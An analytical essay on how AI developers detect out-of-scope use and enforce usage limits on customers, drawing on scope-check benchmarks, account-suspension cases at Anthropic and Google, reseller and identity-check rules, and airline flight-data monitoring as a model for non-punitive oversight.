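
*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compared several ways of detecting out-of-scope requests on CLINC150, a set of short requests to a digital assistant. The test has 4,500 requests that belong to 150 permitted kinds and 1,000 that belong to none. The simplest system used word frequencies. Another used RoBERTa, a small language model that the researchers trained on labelled examples. Claude Haiku 4.5 received only a list of the permitted kinds and could answer that a request was out of scope.

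| System | Out-of-scope requests caught | In-scope requests sorted correctly | Typical time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 36.4% | 90.7% | under 0.1 milliseconds |
| RoBERTa | 58.1% | 96.0% | 2.4 milliseconds |
| Claude Haiku | 85.6% | 89.2% | 981 milliseconds |

Claude cost 25 cents per 1,000 requests, while the other two ran on the researchers' own machine at no extra cost. A one-second delay hardly matters for an email assistant but is awkward in a spoken conversation.

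Rodrigues and Vas recommend a language model where handling out-of-scope requests is critical to safety. Their results also imply a drawback they don't discuss, which is that Claude wrongly rejected about 158 of the 4,500 legitimate requests, while RoBERTa wrongly rejected only about 11. These estimates come from the share of out-of-scope requests each model caught and its F1 score, the measure that Moonshot's verifier also uses. The F1 scores were 85.0 for Claude and 73.0 for RoBERTa, which implies that about 84 percent of Claude's rejections were correct, compared with 98 percent of RoBERTa's.

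The difference grows when out-of-scope requests are rare. They made up 18 percent of the test. If they made up 1 percent of a product's 100,000 requests and the error rates stayed the same, Claude would catch 856 of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests and wrongly reject about 3,500 legitimate ones, while RoBERTa would catch 581 and wrongly reject about 240. Claude is the better choice if a wrongly rejected customer only has to rephrase a question, but RoBERTa may be better if the rejection cuts the customer off. A deployer could also run a fast classifier on every request and send only the doubtful ones to a language model.

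Claude was also more flexible. When Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa on 75 kinds of request and tested it on the other 75, it got none right, because it could only give the labels it had learned. Claude got about 94 percent right on each half when given the list of request types for that half. A developer supervising thousands of different apps would need this flexibility, since it could hardly train a separate classifier for each one.

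### Reading the model's internal activity

A scope check can also examine what happens inside the model as it processes a request. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) tried this on two sizes of Gemma 2, an open-weight model family from Google. The method needs only examples of in-scope text, which helps because a deployer can't collect examples of everything users might ask.

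A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers. Shaheen and Mendelson used a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network, to convert each list into about 16,000 features. Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to a recognisable topic, such as company acquisitions. The researchers discarded features that are active in almost any text and kept the ten strongest at each layer.

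They then counted how often feature i at one layer appeared with feature j at the next in the in-scope texts. This gives an estimated probability:

p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD)

Here C(i, j) is the count for that pair, N(i) is the total for all pairs that begin with i, and D is the number of features. The constant α keeps the probability above zero for a pair that never occurred. The anomaly score of a new text is the average of −ln p over its pairs of features at all layers. If α is negligible, a pair with a probability of 0.08 adds 2.5 to the total before averaging, and one with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9. A text with many unfamiliar pairs gets a high score, and the check rejects it.

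Shaheen and Mendelson compared the method with an older one, which trains a copy of the model on in-scope text and measures how much more likely a new text is under the copy than under the original. For the smaller Gemma model, the table shows how many in-scope texts each method would wrongly reject if a deployer set it to catch 95 percent of out-of-scope texts.

| In scope | Out of scope | Internal activity | Comparison with trained copy |
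|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Short sentence pairs (RTE) | 3% | 0.2% |
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews (IMDB) | 62% | 0.7% |
| News on one topic | News on three other topics | 3–51% | 67–80% |
| Five kinds of voice command | Two other kinds | 15% | 15% |
| 150 kinds of request (CLINC150) | Any other request | 83% | 56% |

The older method was nearly perfect when the two sets of text looked very different. Reading the model's internal activity worked better on news stories, where the style was the same and only the topic changed. Neither method was usable on CLINC150, the closest of these tests to a real assistant. A product would have turned away 83 percent of legitimate requests, or 48 percent with the larger Gemma model.

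Shaheen and Mendelson think the features were too coarse to separate 150 narrow kinds of request. Claude did far better on the same data, although the comparison is rough because Claude is a newer model and received the list of permitted requests.

Some of the errors on news stories arose because the categories overlap. When business news was in scope and technology news was not, the technology stories wrongly accepted were mostly about earnings, such as a report of Intel's higher profits, and a person might well have classed them as business news too. Software is unlikely to identify the limits of a product's scope if the deployer can't define them clearly.

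The method's features have readable labels, so a reviewer could see that the check accepted a story because of features for acquisitions and financial results, and judge whether that was sensible. But the method requires access to the model's internal numbers, so a company that rents a closed model can't use it.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a developer has 100,000 customers and 1 percent of them use its model outside the limits. The developer's detector catches 95 percent of these customers and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. Both rates are better than those of most of the scope checks above.

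| Customers | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the limits | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Within the limits | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |

The detector flags 2,930 customers, but only 950 of them, or 32 percent, have exceeded a limit. Suspending every flagged customer would punish about two innocent customers for each guilty one. Detecting every customer who exceeded a limit would add 50 correct flags but leave the 1,980 wrong ones. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent would reduce the wrong flags to 99, so the developer should usually work on false alarms first.

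Human review can also help. If reviewers cleared 95 percent of the innocent customers who were flagged, only 99 would remain. But this works only if the reviewers look at evidence the detector didn't use. If they only confirm that the signals are present, they will repeat its mistakes.

On 18 April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts belonging to Belo, a Latin American company with an app for international transfers and prepaid cards. Financial Express reproduces the notice, in which Anthropic wrote that its automated systems had found "a high volume of signals" of violations and that its team had reviewed them. The notice didn't identify the signals or the rule that Belo had supposedly broken. Belo's staff lost their conversation histories and the connections between Claude and their other software.

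Pato Molina, Belo's chief technology officer, complained publicly that the only way to appeal was to fill in an online form. Anthropic restored the accounts more than 15 hours after his first post. Anthropic said it had investigated the appeal and apologised for the inconvenience, according to Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions*. Molina concluded that the suspensions were apparently a false positive and credited social media for getting the accounts restored. Anthropic may have reached the appeal through its ordinary process, but a company whose complaint drew less attention would have reason to worry about its own appeal.

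The Belo case shows that staff review doesn't always catch a false alarm, and how much harm one error can do when a developer suspends a whole organisation. Anthropic could have asked Belo for an explanation first, unless it believed the matter was urgent. Its usage policy lets it warn customers or slow their access as well as suspend them.

Anthropic's published figures give a sense of how often it bans accounts by mistake, though they cover every kind of violation. From January to June 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts and received 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 succeeded (Anthropic, 2026). In the same months of 2025, it banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals, of which about 1,000 succeeded (Anthropic, 2025). The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3 percent to about 11 percent.

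This could mean that Anthropic's detectors got worse, that its reviewers became more willing to admit errors, or that more innocent people appealed. The later figures may also count more kinds of bans, because their description includes breaches of Anthropic's terms of service and its rules on supported regions. Successful appeals came to less than 0.4 percent of bans in 2026, but that isn't the error rate. Many wrongly banned people may never appeal, while someone who creates thousands of accounts automatically won't appeal each one.

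### Google's Antigravity suspensions

Excessive load should be easier to judge than field of use because a developer can measure it directly. But Google's suspensions in February 2026 show that a developer can measure load accurately and still make a bad decision about the customer.

Antigravity is Google's platform for writing software with AI agents. Some subscribers, including people paying $250 a month, used their Antigravity logins to run OpenClaw, a third-party open-source agent. This let them use Google's Gemini models far more than Google had planned. Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, said the extra traffic had "tremendously degraded the quality of service" for other customers, VentureBeat reports. Google blocked the accounts without warning.

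The signal was the share of an account's traffic that came from outside tools. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that this share exceeded 90 percent in many of the blocked accounts. Such a high share is strong evidence that a customer was using the service in a way Google hadn't intended, but it doesn't show the customer's motive. Mohan called the usage "malicious" while admitting that some of the users hadn't known about the rule.

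Google said that it had cut off only Antigravity, but some users disputed this. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer posted a reply from Google's support staff. According to the reply, the suspension also covered Gemini CLI, a separate coding tool, and other services that shared a programming interface with it. If the reply is genuine, the users were at least partly right. The staff also cited the customer's use of OpenClaw "for testing purposes" as the violation, so a brief experiment may have been enough for a suspension.

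Others said they hadn't broken the rule. In *I got banned in AntiGravity*, Mauricio_Thales wrote that he had used another outside tool, OpenCode, but had never connected it to his Google account. Google's representative answered by quoting the terms of service. Nobody outside Google could check either side's claim.

On 27 February, Google restored access for everyone it had restricted for using outside tools. According to its announcement, reproduced on DeepakNess, a developer's blog, Google kept its ban on those tools and promised clear steps for restoring accounts in future. It also named the forbidden tools and told people who wanted to use them to buy access through its pay-per-use programming interface.

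VentureBeat notes that a week before the suspensions, OpenAI announced it was hiring OpenClaw's creator, so Google may also have wanted to hinder a rival. But Google still let customers use OpenClaw if they paid by the token, which suggests its main concern was the cost of heavy use on a flat subscription.

Google would have done better to enforce an hourly limit on each subscriber's tokens than to suspend accounts. The limit could have protected its other customers without requiring Google to judge anyone's intentions. Anthropic had a similar rule for Claude subscriptions but left it unenforced from February 2024 until early 2026, according to Engineer's Codex's *DevTools Summary*. Anthropic then began to identify the program sending each request, which VentureBeat calls "client fingerprinting". A program that fails the check gets no answer, but the customer can keep the account.

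### Resellers

A developer knows even less about customers who reach its models through another company's gateway or router, a service that passes requests from many customers to suitable models. To the developer, 5,000 of these customers may look like one very busy account. If the developer finds a violation, it can suspend the whole gateway, which cuts off every customer, or rely on the gateway's operator to identify the customer responsible.

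Since 20 November 2026, companies have needed OpenAI's approval before giving others direct access to its models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), an approved company must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, deal with any problems and align its enforcement with other services. Without this alignment, a customer who loses access through one gateway could move to another.

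The rule restores for resellers some of the checks that OpenAI dropped for all developers in 2022. It lets OpenAI ask questions before any harm occurs, whereas monitoring can find a violation only after it has begun. But a company doesn't need approval just to build a model into its own app, so the rule wouldn't have applied when PIRG's testers signed up as toy makers.

Anthropic bans unauthorised resale, including services that route requests through consumer subscriptions or disguise the program in use. Both companies' rules will be easier to enforce against gateways that advertise openly. A reseller that already breaks the terms has little reason to seek approval.

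### New accounts

A customer who loses an account can open another. Anthropic forbids this, as well as giving a banned person access through someone else's account and spreading activity over several accounts to avoid detection. Spreading activity is effective because many thresholds apply to a single account. If a developer reviews any account that sends more than 1,000 medical questions a day, a company can stay below the threshold by sending 5,000 evenly through ten accounts, or 500 from each.

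To catch people who evade limits by using several accounts, developers can look for accounts that share a payment card, a device, an internet address or the same standing instructions. Google may have done something similar, since Engineer's Codex reports that one developer created a new account and found it restricted immediately. But people in the same office can share an internet address, and two honest companies can copy the same sample instructions. Linking accounts therefore catches more evasion, but each false alarm affects more people.

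Identity checks make a new account harder to get. On a help page preserved in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026), Anthropic says it verifies some users to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations. From 8 July 2026, Anthropic can require a photo ID and a selfie when it suspects abuse or an underage user, according to *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), a post on a personal site. Corporate customers and API users are exempt.

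Exempting business customers from identity checks makes sense if Anthropic already knows more about them. But for enforcing usage limits, the exemption leaves out the customers who matter most, because a company with API access can put the model in front of thousands of people, while someone chatting on a personal account mainly affects themselves. Asking a company to prove its identity would be less intrusive than asking an individual for a selfie, and would make it harder for the company to return under another name after a suspension.

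### Privacy and confidentiality

To infer the field of use, a person or a program has to read what people write. Requests from counselling apps and law firms contain intimate or confidential information about their users and clients. If a classifier wrongly flags 2 percent of these customers, and staff then read their conversations, the false alarms harm privacy even if nobody loses an account.

Confidentiality can also limit or prevent monitoring. Some business customers pay for arrangements under which the developer doesn't keep their requests. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but the developer can't look back over a month of requests for patterns. Anthropic can't read requests sent on the US military's classified networks.

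The objection to reading content is much weaker for other kinds of limit. A developer can tell from token counts, request rates and model names that a customer is exceeding the recommended input length or still using an outdated snapshot, without reading any content. It could then warn the customer automatically. Developers that already bill by the token have little excuse for not doing this, since a false alarm would take the customer only as long as reading an email.

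The deployer should do most of the monitoring for limits on field of use, because it already has the text and users have chosen to deal with the deployer. The developer could then ask for totals, such as the number of requests that the deployer's scope check rejected. This depends on deployers being honest, so developers would still need to do some detection themselves for uses that could cause serious harm.

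### How airlines monitor flights

Airlines have long collected detailed data on how their crews fly without treating every departure from the limits as an offence. In flight data monitoring, a recorder on the aircraft stores measurements such as speed, height, bank angle and engine settings throughout each flight. The airline later uses software to compare these measurements with preset thresholds. For instance, the software might flag any aircraft that descends faster than 1,000 feet per minute while less than 1,000 feet above the ground.

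The software reports each such case as an exceedance, often with a severity grade. An analyst first checks that the exceedance was real and not a sensor fault. The airline then looks for patterns. If one crew comes in too steeply, a conversation with them may be enough. If many crews do so at the same airport, the cause is more likely to be the approach procedure or air traffic control's instructions, in which case retraining the pilots would achieve little.

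Pilots would resist flight-data monitoring if one bad landing could end their careers, so these programmes protect them. The airline normally removes names from the data. In the United States, usually only a trusted intermediary, often a pilot from the union, can identify the crew and ask what happened. The FAA has committed not to use data from approved programmes to punish airlines or their staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. International standards require non-punitive monitoring for large airliners, but in the United States monitoring is voluntary.

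Investigators used such data after a crash in Bedford, Massachusetts, in 2014. A Gulfstream business jet had run off the runway with its flight controls locked, killing all seven people on board. A proper check of the controls before take-off would have revealed the lock. The NTSB found from the aircraft's recorder that the two pilots had not done a complete check before 98 percent of their previous 175 take-offs. This evidence was on the aircraft before the crash, but nobody had used it to correct the pilots.

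The National Business Aviation Association then examined recorded data from about 144,000 flights by other business jets. Crews had skipped all or part of the manufacturer's required check before nearly 18 percent of take-offs. Without the recordings, operators could have assumed that the Bedford crew was a rare exception.

The evidence that monitoring prevents accidents is less direct. Airlines report that exceedances become less common after they start monitoring, but crews may just learn to stay barely inside the thresholds. Airline accidents are too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison, and training and warning systems improved over the same decades. Monitoring also covers only what the sensors record. It wouldn't have revealed the worn nut on Alaska Airlines Flight 261, because no sensor measured the wear.

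AI developers could copy much of this for limits that customers exceed by mistake. A deployer could report how many of its requests exceeded the recommended length and how often the answers were wrong, without sending any of the text. If hundreds of deployers reported the same problem, the developer would know that its limit was unclear or its model needed work. Deployers would report honestly only if the developer promised not to suspend them for what they reported. The promise would need to exclude deliberate acts, as the FAA's does, because a company running scams has no interest in the developer's safety record.
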